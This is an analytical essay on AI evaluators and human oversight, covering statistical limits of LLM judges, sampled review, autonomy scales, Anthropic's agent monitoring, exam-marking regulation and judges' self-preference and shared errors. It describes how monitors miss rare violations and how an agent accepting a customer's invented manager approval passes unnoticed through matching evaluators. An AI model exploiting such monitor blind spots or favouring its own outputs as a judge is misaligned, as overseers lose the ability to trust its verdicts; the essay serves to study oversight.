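Dorner and colleagues proved a stricter limit for pass-or-fail scores. With simple random samples, no unbiased method can use machine verdicts to multiply the effective number of human verdicts by more than $1/(1 - \rho^2)$. If the judge makes at least as many mistakes as the model it is judging, $\rho^2$ cannot exceed 0.5, so machine verdicts can at most double the effective number of human ones.

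Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong, and its judge also makes 100 mistakes. In the mildest case, the judge catches every wrong answer but also rejects 100 right ones. Only half of its 200 rejections are then correct, even though 90% of its verdicts are correct overall. The squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the correct ones is 0.44, so the saving is at most a factor of 1.8.

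In the experiments, the best possible saving with pass-or-fail verdicts stayed below a factor of two, often well below, except when leading models of the time judged a much weaker one. The proof does not depend on the models tested, which have changed since 2024. It applies to the case that developers care about most, a new model that may be better than any available judge.

The proof assumes that judging is about as hard as doing the task, but marking a maths answer with an answer key is much easier than solving the problem. If the judge makes only a quarter as many mistakes as the model, the ceiling on the saving rises from a factor of two to a factor of eight. More elaborate sampling could also help, although dividing the cases into groups rarely took the saving past two in the researchers' tests of leading models.

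The same work gives Soboroff's ceiling a firmer basis. Dorner and colleagues proved that, on questions with two possible answers, scoring by a judge's answers reverses the correct ranking of models that are right wherever the judge is right and also on some questions the judge gets wrong. Each additional question such a model gets right is marked as a mistake. Real models do not fit this pattern exactly, but the ranking of ten leading models changed a good deal when Llama 3 70B, which was right on 79% of a well-known test, supplied the answer key.

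A machine judge that agrees with people on 85% of verdicts can still misrank models, because it may overrate one by 15 points and underrate another by 15. Without further information, a team can rely on its ranking only for models that differ by more than 30 points, and leading models often differ by two or three.

### What a random sample misses

Correcting the average does not change the individual verdicts. In the example with 10,000 replies, the reviewers found 33 that should not have passed. If the rate is the same among the replies that nobody checked, about 800 more should not have passed, and the team does not know which ones.

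Rare violations are even harder. Suppose an evaluator has cleared 10,000 transcripts and 10 of them contain a violation. The chance that a random check of 400 includes at least one is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{400}{10{,}000}\right)^{10} \approx 0.34$$

If 10 of 10,000 transcripts contain a violation, reviewers who read a random sample of 400 will find none about two times out of three. They would have to read about 2,600 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Finding none in 400 is still some evidence, because that result would be unlikely if the 10,000 contained more than about 75 violations. That may be enough for a rule about polite language, but not for a rule where a single violation means that an agent has deleted a customer's records.

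Reading the most suspicious transcripts first finds more violations for the same effort, but the transcripts read no longer represent the whole collection. Kim's estimator can still estimate violations across the collection, because it weights each reviewed case by the inverse of its chance of selection. For example, a team could read every transcript that the evaluator is unsure about and a random 1% of the others. Each violation in that 1% would count as 100 in the estimate. This works only if the team sets the chances of selection itself and every transcript has some chance of being read.

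### Correcting or rubber-stamping

Both designs assume that people reach their own verdicts. Dietz, Clarke's co-author, doubts that they do in the most common set-up, where reviewers see the machine's score and change it if they disagree. Dietz's University of New Hampshire paper, *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, cites a 2024 experiment by Agudo and colleagues in which people who saw the system's assessment first usually went along with it, even when it was wrong. If the team also feeds the corrections back to the judge as examples, the judge learns from people who were mostly repeating its own scores.

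Few controlled experiments have studied people who review an AI evaluator. Agreement was higher at TREC 2024 when assessors could see UMBRELA's grades, but this is only weak evidence of how seeing a machine's grades affects reviewers.

Rubber-stamping would make the estimate from sampled review less accurate while making it look more precise. Suppose the reviewers of the 400 replies see the machine's verdicts first and change only 10 of the 50 they would otherwise have disputed, 7 passes and 3 fails. The gap between the human and machine pass rates shrinks from four points to one, so the corrected pass rate becomes 73% instead of 70%. The standard error also falls, from 0.018 to 0.009, because the human and machine scores now hardly differ.

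Dietz accepts that having people judge first removes the anchor, but says that it creates another problem because people are poor at condensing a long answer and a complicated rubric into one number. Dietz also cites Shankar and colleagues (2024) on *criteria drift*, in which people change their criteria as they grade, partly in response to the outputs they happen to see, so a reviewer's fortieth verdict may follow a different standard from her first. The eight experts interviewed for *Human-Centered Design Recommendations for LLM-as-a-judge* (Pan, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2024) also needed help to develop good criteria.

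Dietz prefers to have experts decide what information a good answer must contain, and to have an LLM check the answers for that information. This uses the experts' knowledge and spares them the repetitive reading, but it means they design the test rather than judge individual answers.

Even when reviewers correct the machine's errors, a manager who looks only at the final results can misjudge the machine. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, calls this *masking*. If a system is right two thirds of the time and reviewers catch 70% of its errors, the delivered work is right 90% of the time. A manager who sees only the 90% may conclude that the system can work with less oversight and cut the reviews. Azevedo is an independent researcher whose evidence comes mostly from simulations, but the arithmetic is simple. A team can avoid this mistake by keeping the machine's original verdict next to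 the corrected one and using the original to decide how much independence to give the machine.

### New scales for agents

While statisticians worked on these designs, other researchers drew up new scales for AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) name each of their five levels after the role left to the user. The examples in the right-hand column are invented and show how an agent that evaluates other agents' transcripts might work at each level.

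| User's role | What the agent does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Acts on the user's commands | Checks one passage when the reviewer asks |
| 2. Collaborator | Plans and works together with the user, who can change its work or take over | Shares the transcripts with her and lets her rewrite its verdicts |
| 3. Consultant | Leads the work and asks the user for expertise and preferences | Judges the transcripts but asks her how to apply a vague rule |
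| 4. Approver | Involves the user only if it fails or meets a risk that requires approval | Clears most transcripts but asks before it suspends an agent |
| 5. Observer | Does everything, while the user can read the logs and switch it off | Clears, flags and suspends without asking |

An "approver" has a weaker position than a "consultant", though the name may suggest the opposite. Feng's approver sees only the actions that meet certain conditions, whereas the person at Sheridan and Verplank's level 5 approves every action. Escalation to a person fits this fourth level of Feng's well. The paper lists as an open question how to keep users at this level from losing interest and giving meaningless approvals. Dietz has the same worry about reviewers.

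Sampled review does not fit neatly on the scale. Nobody intervenes in individual verdicts, so a team that reads 400 random cases a week and corrects its figures counts as an observer, and so does a team that keeps the logs and never reads them. But the first team knows far more about its evaluator.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts these roles to sort a company's own agents by risk, and requires stricter controls at the higher levels. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) has a separate five-level scale for software work, from AL0 to AL4, and matches each level to a range on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Its labels are easy to confuse with those of the research organisation Epoch AI, whose scale runs from AL0 to AL5.

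### Anthropic's index of its own research

In September 2026, the AI developer Anthropic used Epoch AI's scale to report how much of its research and development its model Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the levels. At AL0, AI is not involved. At AL3, it does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At AL5, it works with no human in the loop.

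Anthropic placed 26% of its AI R&D work at AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February. It placed over 90% at AL3 or higher and nothing at AL5. It examined internal records such as Slack messages and had its own models rate how much of the work AI had done. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company names the use of AI to evaluate AI-generated work as a difficulty.

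A rise from 1% to 26% is too large for ordinary rating errors to explain, unless the standard or the rating model changed in between. The exact level is less certain, but checking it with a sampled review would take little work. If people rated 400 randomly chosen tasks, their ratings alone would give an estimate with a standard error of about two percentage points.

"Supervises" is also vague about what the person does at AL4. She might read every line of the result or look at a summary once a day. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic by June, so people clearly still read some of the code. Such a bottleneck gives a company a strong reason to review only part of it.

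### Monitoring and release decisions

Anthropic already monitors its agents in a similar way. In August, about 30,000 agents ran at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out, and it blocked about one decision in 47,000 that month. A second system reads the transcripts afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reach a person, Mint reports.

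Jung and colleagues did not test escalation on this scale. People read one in 2,000 flagged transcripts. Business Today gives the flagging rate as one or two per 1,000 transcripts, which implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, so people read roughly one in every 1 to 2 million of all transcripts. They could not read a substantial share of so many. A random sample of 400 unflagged transcripts a week would seldom turn up a rare violation, but it would give an upper bound on how common violations are among the transcripts that the monitors cleared.

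A company can also check an evaluator against a record that does not depend on opinion. Anthropic has a model sort sessions with its coding tool, Claude Code, by what the user was trying to do. In more than 90% of the sessions that the model classified as creating or modifying code, automatic logs showed that code had changed. This is a good check on the sessions that received the label, but it would miss coding sessions that the model classified as something else. For many judgments, such as whether medical advice is safe, no such log exists.

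Anthropic's figures suggest that people still decide what to deploy, though they may have read little of the evidence themselves. AL5 includes deploying a solution without human involvement, and the company says that Claude had not reached this level in any of the work it measured.

Outsiders may be able to find out more, because Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several organisations work inside the company with access comparable to its employees', as Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. In a separate project, Anthropic let the research group METR examine internal data and interview staff. METR concluded that the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder,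 said that METR had been free to reach its own conclusions. He also said that Anthropic had removed a great deal from the published report, and accepted that this makes METR's work harder for others to check.

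## Where the four taxonomies disagree about the same judgments

Anthropic's index describes how independently Claude works, but not how much harm a mistake would do, and other scales have different omissions. The table below classifies the six judgments introduced at the beginning under all four taxonomies. The level of automation and the human's position in the loop depend on how an organisation uses its evaluator, so each row includes an example arrangement.

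| Judgment and arrangement | Level (1978) | Loop position | IMDRF category | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Maths answer: the evaluator marks a chatbot's answers in a test, and engineers can look up any mark | 8 | Out | I (analogy) | Not high-risk, but high-risk if it marks students' answers (law) |
| 2. Better chatbot reply: each verdict moves a public ranking, and the site publishes it | 7 | Out | I (analogy) | Not high-risk (law) |
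| 3. Agent transcripts: a person reads the flagged ones and no others | 4 if flagged, 9 if cleared | In if flagged, out if cleared | III (analogy) | Not high-risk, but high-risk if it assesses employees (law) |
| 4. Medical advice: the evaluator blocks replies it considers unsafe and sends the rest to the patient, and managers can read the logs | 8 | Out | III, if it counts as a medical device | High-risk, if it is a device that needs an outside assessment (law) |
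| 5. Exam essay: an examiner reads the essay and must approve the evaluator's mark | 5 | In | II (analogy) | High-risk (law) |
| 6. Model release: a manager decides after reading a summary of AI verdicts that recommends release | 4 for the release, 8 for the verdicts | In for the release, out for the verdicts | III (analogy) | Not high-risk, though the largest models need an evaluation (law) |

All the entries are unofficial readings, and other careful readers might choose differently. "Law" means the AI Act's binding text covers the question, although its duties for high-risk systems start only in December 2027 or later. "Analogy" means the entry applies a medical category to something outside medicine. The levels and loop positions have no legal force for any of the six judgments. Their definitions fit any machine that makes decisions, but choosing the level requires interpretation.

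Only the fourth row applies the IMDRF categories in their own field, medicine. Checking whether two medicines go together supports the safe use of a medicine, which N12 lists under "drive". The condition counts as critical because a bad combination can do serious harm and the patient is asking without a professional's help. This gives category III, though someone who thinks blocking a reply is closer to treatment could argue for IV. The other rows are analogies, in which a lost university place or a deleted customer database stands in for a serious condition, and the release of a dangerous model for a critical one.

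### What a human check changes

Suppose the exam board in the fifth row stops asking examiners to approve the marks, so the marks count at once and examiners receive a report afterwards. The evaluator's level rises from 5 to 7, and the examiners are no longer in the loop. By the medical analogy, the evaluator moves from "drive" to "diagnose" and from category II to III, because its output now settles the mark instead of guiding an examiner. It is high-risk under the AI Act both before and after the change.

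The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that the European Commission's draft guidelines disregard a human check when classifying a system, because the check cannot change the system's purpose or area of use. The check helps define the class in the levels and loop schemes, whereas in the Act it is one of the duties that follow from the class.

If adding a person lowered the legal class, a company could get lighter duties by hiring a reviewer who has no time to read anything, which would create the false reassurance Green worries about. The Act's approach avoids this, but it also puts a board whose examiners read every essay carefully in the same class as one whose examiners glance at a weekly chart.

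Another European law, the GDPR, takes the opposite approach. Its Article 22 covers decisions based *solely* on automated processing, so it matters whether the examiner really decides. The same board's examiners could make no difference to the evaluator's class under the AI Act but still take the board's marks out of Article 22, as long as they do not simply adopt whatever the evaluator proposes. The results differ because the AI Act classifies products by their intended purpose, while Article 22 applies to actual decisions, after a person has had a chance to take part.

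### How much is at stake

The evaluator that marks a chatbot's maths answers and the one that clears medical advice are both at level 8, with people out of the loop. But a marking mistake loses the chatbot a point in a test, while a mistake in clearing medical advice may put a patient in hospital.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens made harm one of the criteria for choosing a level of automation, so a designer who takes the patient's risk seriously should pick a lower level for the medical evaluator. But a reader who sees only the level she chose, such as an 8, cannot tell whether she considered that risk.

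The AI Act accounts for stakes, but only coarsely, by area of use. An evaluator that marks either a weekly school spelling test or a final university exam is probably high-risk, because both evaluate learning outcomes. An evaluator that helps a developer decide whether to release a model to millions of people is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. By the IMDRF analogy, the release decision would rank higher, in category III, and the spelling test would be in category I. The Act's separate chapter on the largest models has no rules on human oversight comparable to those for high-risk systems.

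Williamson (2026) comes closer to the IMDRF's approach in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for England's exam regulator, Ofqual. Williamson argues that a marking system needs more evidence of validity as the stakes rise and as the AI has more influence on the final result. An AI that marks alone therefore needs stronger evidence than one that only checks human marks. Stakes and influence are almost the IMDRF's two axes, although Williamson does not divide them into categories.

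Stakes also depend on whether one counts a single verdict or all of them together. A single verdict hardly moves a public ranking, which is why the second row is in category I, but a hundred thousand verdicts may decide which chatbot a hospital buys. N12 assesses what wrong information would do to a patient or to public health, which works well when each output concerns one patient but less well when judgments matter only in aggregate.

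### Cases that nobody sees

In the third row, a company's agents might produce 10,000 transcripts in a day, of which the evaluator flags 200. The company can truthfully tell its customers that a person reviews every flagged transcript and decides what to do about it. A human is therefore in the loop for those 200 verdicts. Clearing the other 9,800 transcripts is also a verdict on each one, and those verdicts are at level 9 because the program decides which transcripts are worth reporting.

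Among the classes in the four taxonomies, only the IMDRF's conditional autonomy describes both halves of this arrangement. N12, the IMDRF's older document, gives the whole product a single category, so the table has to use the riskier half. Nobody reads the transcripts the evaluator clears, so a clearance ends the search, as a negative result from a screening test does, and N12 lists screening under "treat or diagnose". If the evaluator only moved suspicious transcripts to the top of a list that somebody read to the end, it would "drive" the search, and the category would be II.

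The AI Act has no category for cases that a machine clears without human review. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to monitor it and override its output, but it doesn't require anyone to check what the system has cleared. Article 22 of the GDPR helps people who learn that a machine has refused them something, but when an evaluator clears a transcript in which an agent leaked a customer's address, the customer doesn't know there was a verdict to contest.

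Ofqual's rules for remote exams raise the same problem. In December 2023, Ofqual told awarding organisations, the bodies that set and mark exams, that using AI as the sole remote invigilator was unlikely to comply with its regulations (Ofqual, 2024). If software watches 1,000 candidates through their webcams and a person reviews only the 30 recordings it flags, the software is the only invigilator for the other 970. Whether this arrangement complies depends on whether "sole" refers to the exam as a whole or to each candidate.

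Ofqual's April 2026 advice on cheating has a similar limit. According to Digital Watch's *England’s Ofqual advises awarding bodies on AI risks in qualifications*, awarding organisations should treat detection tools as evidence but not as the sole basis for a finding, because the tools produce false positives and false negatives. This protects honest students whom the software flags, since somebody has to look for other evidence before punishing them, but it does little about cheating the software misses, because no investigation begins.

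### When a mark counts as a decision

The stages model treats giving an essay 14 out of 20 as analysis, and awarding the student that mark as a separate choice. In the SCHUFA case, by contrast, the EU's highest court held that a credit score was itself a decision if the recipient drew strongly on it. Ofqual's view differs from both and doesn't depend on how much anyone relies on the score.

Ofqual wrote to all awarding organisations in September 2023 to say that AI may not be the sole marker of students' work. The policy paper's grounds are that the regulations require human judgement in marking, and that AI marks may be biased, inaccurate or opaque, which could make the results unfair. *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work*, a notice from the awarding organisation Gateway Qualifications, quotes the definition behind the requirement for human judgement, in which an assessor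 is "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking". A machine's mark is therefore not an official mark until a person has exercised judgement.

Ofqual repeated the rule in a January 2026 blog post, *Using AI in marking*, which described AI as "nowhere near ready to take over high stakes marking". Ofqual replaced the 2024 policy paper on 16 July 2026. Its announcement, as relayed by BATOD, an association of teachers of deaf children, in *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*, describes the regulatory approach as unchanged, so the ban on sole marking by AI presumably still stands.

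The fifth row of the table may not satisfy Ofqual, even though an examiner reads every essay and approves every mark. Williamson writes that using AI as a "sole or primary marker" would not comply, and an evaluator that proposes every mark looks very much like the primary marker, even if it is not the sole one. The 2024 policy paper mentions only sole marking. Williamson lists several designs for a future in which AI does the first marking, including a second human mark for every answer, a second mark for some of them, or experts who only monitor the statistics. She calls the amount of human involvement needed "a key regulatory question".

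Ofqual does not count computer-based marking as AI if human experts set the marking rules and the system cannot go beyond them. An ordinary program that compares a student's "42" with the answer key is therefore outside the rule, while an LLM with the same key is inside it. This distinction seems odd for a single number, because the two will almost always give the same mark. It makes more sense when students have to show their working, because the LLM must then judge whether an unexpected method deserves credit.

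### Judgments closed to machines

Sheridan and Verplank's table doesn't reserve any decision for people, and neither do the loop positions, although Human Rights Watch used them to argue for a ban. A manufacturer can still seek approval for a product in the IMDRF's category IV, which means very high risk. Only the law bars machines from making certain judgments, and it rarely does so. The AI Act bans predicting crime from profiling alone, and it normally forbids acting on a remote biometric match until two people have confirmed it.

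Ofqual has two grounds for its rule that AI may not mark alone, and they differ on whether better AI could change the rule. The first is that AI makes mistakes, which a better AI could overcome. Ofqual's chief regulator, Sir Ian Bauckham, used this argument when he told MPs that AI was not "yet ready" for sole marking because it still made mistakes and was hard to challenge, as reported in Schools Week's *Ofqual boss ‘signals anxiety’ to DfE about AI in A-level coursework*. The second ground is that an assessor is a person, which would rule out sole marking by even a perfect AI.

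Dyson (2026), in *More ‘scrutiny’ of coursework plans to protect exams from AI*, reports that Bauckham called in a July speech for rules on what AI can do and what it "absolutely cannot". His examples were again mistakes, hallucinations and biases, although his wording sounds more like a permanent limit.

*The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update*, from an industry body called the e-Assessment Association, disagrees with the emphasis on human judgement. It argues that assessment has never relied on one person's judgement, because exam boards use double marking, moderation and statistical checks to catch tired or inconsistent examiners. It also describes a project in which AI marks matched moderated benchmark marks more than 91% of the time, over tens of thousands of responses. The system sent responses to people when its confidence in the mark was lower.

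That is useful evidence on readiness, but the association doesn't name the project or break the figure down by type of question. Agreement on one-sentence answers would be little evidence of agreement on essays. The history of double marking is also a weak argument against the definition of an assessor, since both markers were people.

Williamson adds that even high agreement with human marks is not enough to make marking valid. For example, long essays may have earned good marks in the past because they usually contained more argument. An evaluator that mostly rewarded length would then agree well with the examiners. Once students found out, they would pad their essays, and the agreement would collapse in the first exam where it mattered. Close agreement is also the wrong target if a board hopes to improve on its examiners.

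A definition alone doesn't justify keeping people, but Ofqual also gives two reasons. Students work for years expecting a trained person to mark their exams, and they must be able to challenge a mark, which is hard if nobody can reliably explain it. The first reason doesn't depend on accuracy, so a machine cannot be the sole marker however accurate it is. This may change, because expectations can shift and Ofqual can amend its rules.

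None of the four taxonomies specifically reserves the sixth judgment, whether to release a new model, for a person.

### Oversight of the average

Sampled review fits poorly into all four taxonomies. Suppose the ranking site in the second row has people judge 400 randomly chosen comparisons each week and corrects the published figures. Every verdict still takes effect without a person, so the level stays at 7, people stay out of the loop by the 2012 definitions, and the IMDRF would call the evaluator autonomous. Only the European expert group's looser 2019 definition might place the reviewers *on* the loop.

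These classes understate the value of the review. Readers of the ranking use only averages, so correcting the average protects almost everything they care about. The same 400 checks would help much less with exam essays, because each student cares about her own mark.

When people check a sample can matter as much as its size. If an exam board checks its sample before publishing results and finds that the evaluator was two marks too harsh on one question, it can have that question re-marked for everyone. A check in October comes after universities have filled their places. Levels of automation distinguish between a person who can stop an action and one who hears about it later, but only for a single action. None of the four taxonomies has a category for a person who can still correct a whole batch.

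### Attempts to connect the schemes

Researchers and regulators have mapped some of these schemes onto others, mostly where both measure the same kind of thing. *Approaching autonomy in medical artificial intelligence* (Bitterman, Aerts and Mak, 2020) adapts the levels for self-driving cars to medicine. Its five levels, from lowest to highest, are data presentation, decision support, conditional automation, high automation and full automation. The software engineering scale from AL0 to AL4 similarly refers back to Sheridan and Verplank. The EU's table for Rule 11, by contrast, matches one set of risk classes to another.

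Connecting autonomy to risk is harder. Someone would have to decide how many steps of autonomy are as dangerous as one step in the severity of a disease, and neither kind of scheme provides a way to do that. The IMDRF knew of both kinds when it wrote N81 but did not combine them. N81 identifies the capacity for "varied degrees of autonomy" as a source of risk distinctive to medical software, and it treats two otherwise identical products as distinct devices if their makers intend them for different contexts. On this view, an evaluator can be classified only for a particular use.

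### Whether schemes with different questions can disagree

One could object that the four taxonomies cannot disagree because they classify different things. The levels of automation describe who acts, the human-in-the-loop categories describe whether the machine waits for a person, the IMDRF categories describe what a wrong output could do, and the AI Act's classes determine which duties a provider has. On this view, the same judgment can rank high in one taxonomy and low in another without contradiction.

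Several of the disagreements disappear on this reading. The levels leave out stakes because they describe authority, so an evaluator can be at level 8 and in category III without contradiction, just as a parcel can be both light and expensive. The dispute over scores also shrinks, because an engineer can place a score in the analysis stage while a court holds the company that produced it responsible for the result. Both "in the loop" and "out of the loop" are correct for transcript screening once the company states which transcripts each term describes.

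The objection fails where two authorities answer the same practical question differently. A program that suggests a lower dose of a medicine and shows its evidence may not be regulated as a medical device in the United States, but in the EU it falls into class IIa or higher under Rule 11. If it uses AI, it is normally also high-risk under the AI Act, no matter how easily a doctor can check its suggestion. American and European regulators disagree about whether the possibility of human review should reduce a manufacturer's duties.

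Exam marking also remains a conflict. EU law might allow an exam board to let an evaluator's marks count automatically while examiners monitor them, if this is adequate oversight for the risks and satisfies Article 22. The same arrangement would break Ofqual's rule in England. An awarding organisation that operates in both places has to follow the stricter rule or run two systems.

The AI Act and the IMDRF categories rank the spelling test and the model release in opposite orders. Their different purposes partly explain this, since the AI Act is meant to protect people's rights in particular areas and the IMDRF categories grade harm to health. But a company with one small review team still has to decide which evaluator to examine first, and the two schemes lead to opposite choices.

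### Accuracy and kinship

None of the four taxonomies uses measured accuracy to assign a class. An evaluator that is right 99% of the time has the same level, loop position, category and legal status as one that is right 70% of the time, if people use them in the same way. This is defensible because accuracy varies from place to place and the AI Act separately requires suitable accuracy. But readers cannot tell from the class alone whether a machine is good enough to make a judgment.

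The taxonomies also don't account for the relationship between the judge and what it judges. This hardly mattered for the older machines, because Sheridan's robot arm had nothing in common with the bolt it was undoing, and a stroke program has nothing in common with a brain. But an AI evaluator may share training data with the system it evaluates, or even be the same model.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, tested whether such judges favour themselves. They took two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, and had all eight answer 620 questions that doctors had asked about real clinical decisions. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, in random order and without the names. For each answer, the researchers calculated

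$$D = \bar{r}_{\text{others}} - r_{\text{own}}$$

Here $r_{\text{own}}$ is the answer's rank from the model that wrote it, and $\bar{r}_{\text{others}}$ is its average rank from the other seven judges. If the model that wrote an answer ranked it second and the others ranked it fourth on average, $D$ is 2.

All eight models favoured their own answers, moving them up by an average of 1.22 places. GPT-5.6 Sol moved its answers up by almost three places, and the smallest Qwen model by a third of a place. Hiding the models' names did not reduce the bias, which was slightly smaller when the judges could see them. Removing the rubric also made little difference. The judges seem to respond to something in the answers themselves, such as style or the kind of evidence they cite.

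Comparing where a model and the other judges rank the same answer avoids a mistake in some earlier research, which treated a model's preference for its own answers as bias. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a strong model may prefer its own answers to a weak model's every time and be right every time. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of its competitors, but the judges as a group also rated its answers best by a wide margin, and its $D$ was only about one place. The Qwen models seldom ranked their own answers first, but they also ranked those answers higher than the other judges did.

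However, the study's design cannot show which judges were right. Perhaps a judge's preference for its own answer sometimes reflects a real strength that the other seven judgments miss. The study shows that the judges tend to prefer their own answers, but because doctors have not finished reviewing those answers, it does not show that this preference leads to worse medical advice.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by using criteria that an ordinary program can check, such as whether a text contains no commas or whether code passes a test. They counted how often a judge passed outputs that had failed a criterion. In the coding tests, GPT-5 was the most accurate of twelve judges, with 97% of its verdicts correct, but it was about 20 times as likely to pass failing code of its own as failing code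 from unrelated models. The researchers report that the bias persists when they control for difficulty, which matters because a strong model's remaining mistakes may be harder to spot.

The results were less dramatic elsewhere. On instructions such as the one about commas, only two judges showed a statistically clear preference for themselves. A majority vote among judges from five families reduced the bias but didn't remove it. On a medical benchmark with more subjective criteria, self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points, easily enough to change the order of the leading models. GPT-5's result in the coding tests matters most for the taxonomies, because repairing them by adding a class for measured accuracy would have given the best grade to the most biased judge.

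### Errors that the judges share

Judges can also share mistakes with the models they grade without favouring any of them. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), judges graded answers against their own, so they marked a wrong answer as correct when they had given the same one. They therefore overrated models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company, and underrated stronger ones.

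Adding more judges helps less than one might hope. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine and calculated how many independent judges it was worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

Here $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar{\phi}$ is the average correlation between any two judges' errors. If their errors were unrelated, $\bar{\phi}$ would be 0 and the panel would count as nine votes. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas we would expect fewer than one such item with nine independent judges.

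Using judges from different companies also does not ensure independence. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different companies were about as correlated as judges from the same one. This seems at odds with the finding that judges especially overrate models from their own company, although that finding came from comparing judges with the models they graded, not with each other. Mixing leading commercial models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download, gave the most independent information of the combinations tested.

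Shared errors limit what a veto or a stop button can do, because a person uses either only when she notices a reason to. Suppose a company requires a manager to approve large payments. A customer writes "your manager has already agreed to this", and the agent treats this as the approval. The evaluator makes the same error and clears the transcript with high confidence. A second evaluator, which checks some of the clearances, agrees. The overseer has the training and authority that the AI Act would demand, and she could stop the agent at any time, but she sees only that the transcripts were cleared, so she has no reason to intervene.

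Escalation would not bring this case to her either, since it passes on only the verdicts the machine is unsure about. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared LLM judges with a cheaper kind of automatic judge and found that the LLMs repeated nearly all of its confident errors, even when set to reason at length. Sending cases from one kind of judge to the other brought only small gains. The study covered two of the cheaper models, and some of the "errors" may reflect disagreement among the human raters.

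A stop button is still useful for obvious failures, such as an agent sending the same payment 500 times. But with the invented approval, nobody will press it until the real manager asks where the money went.
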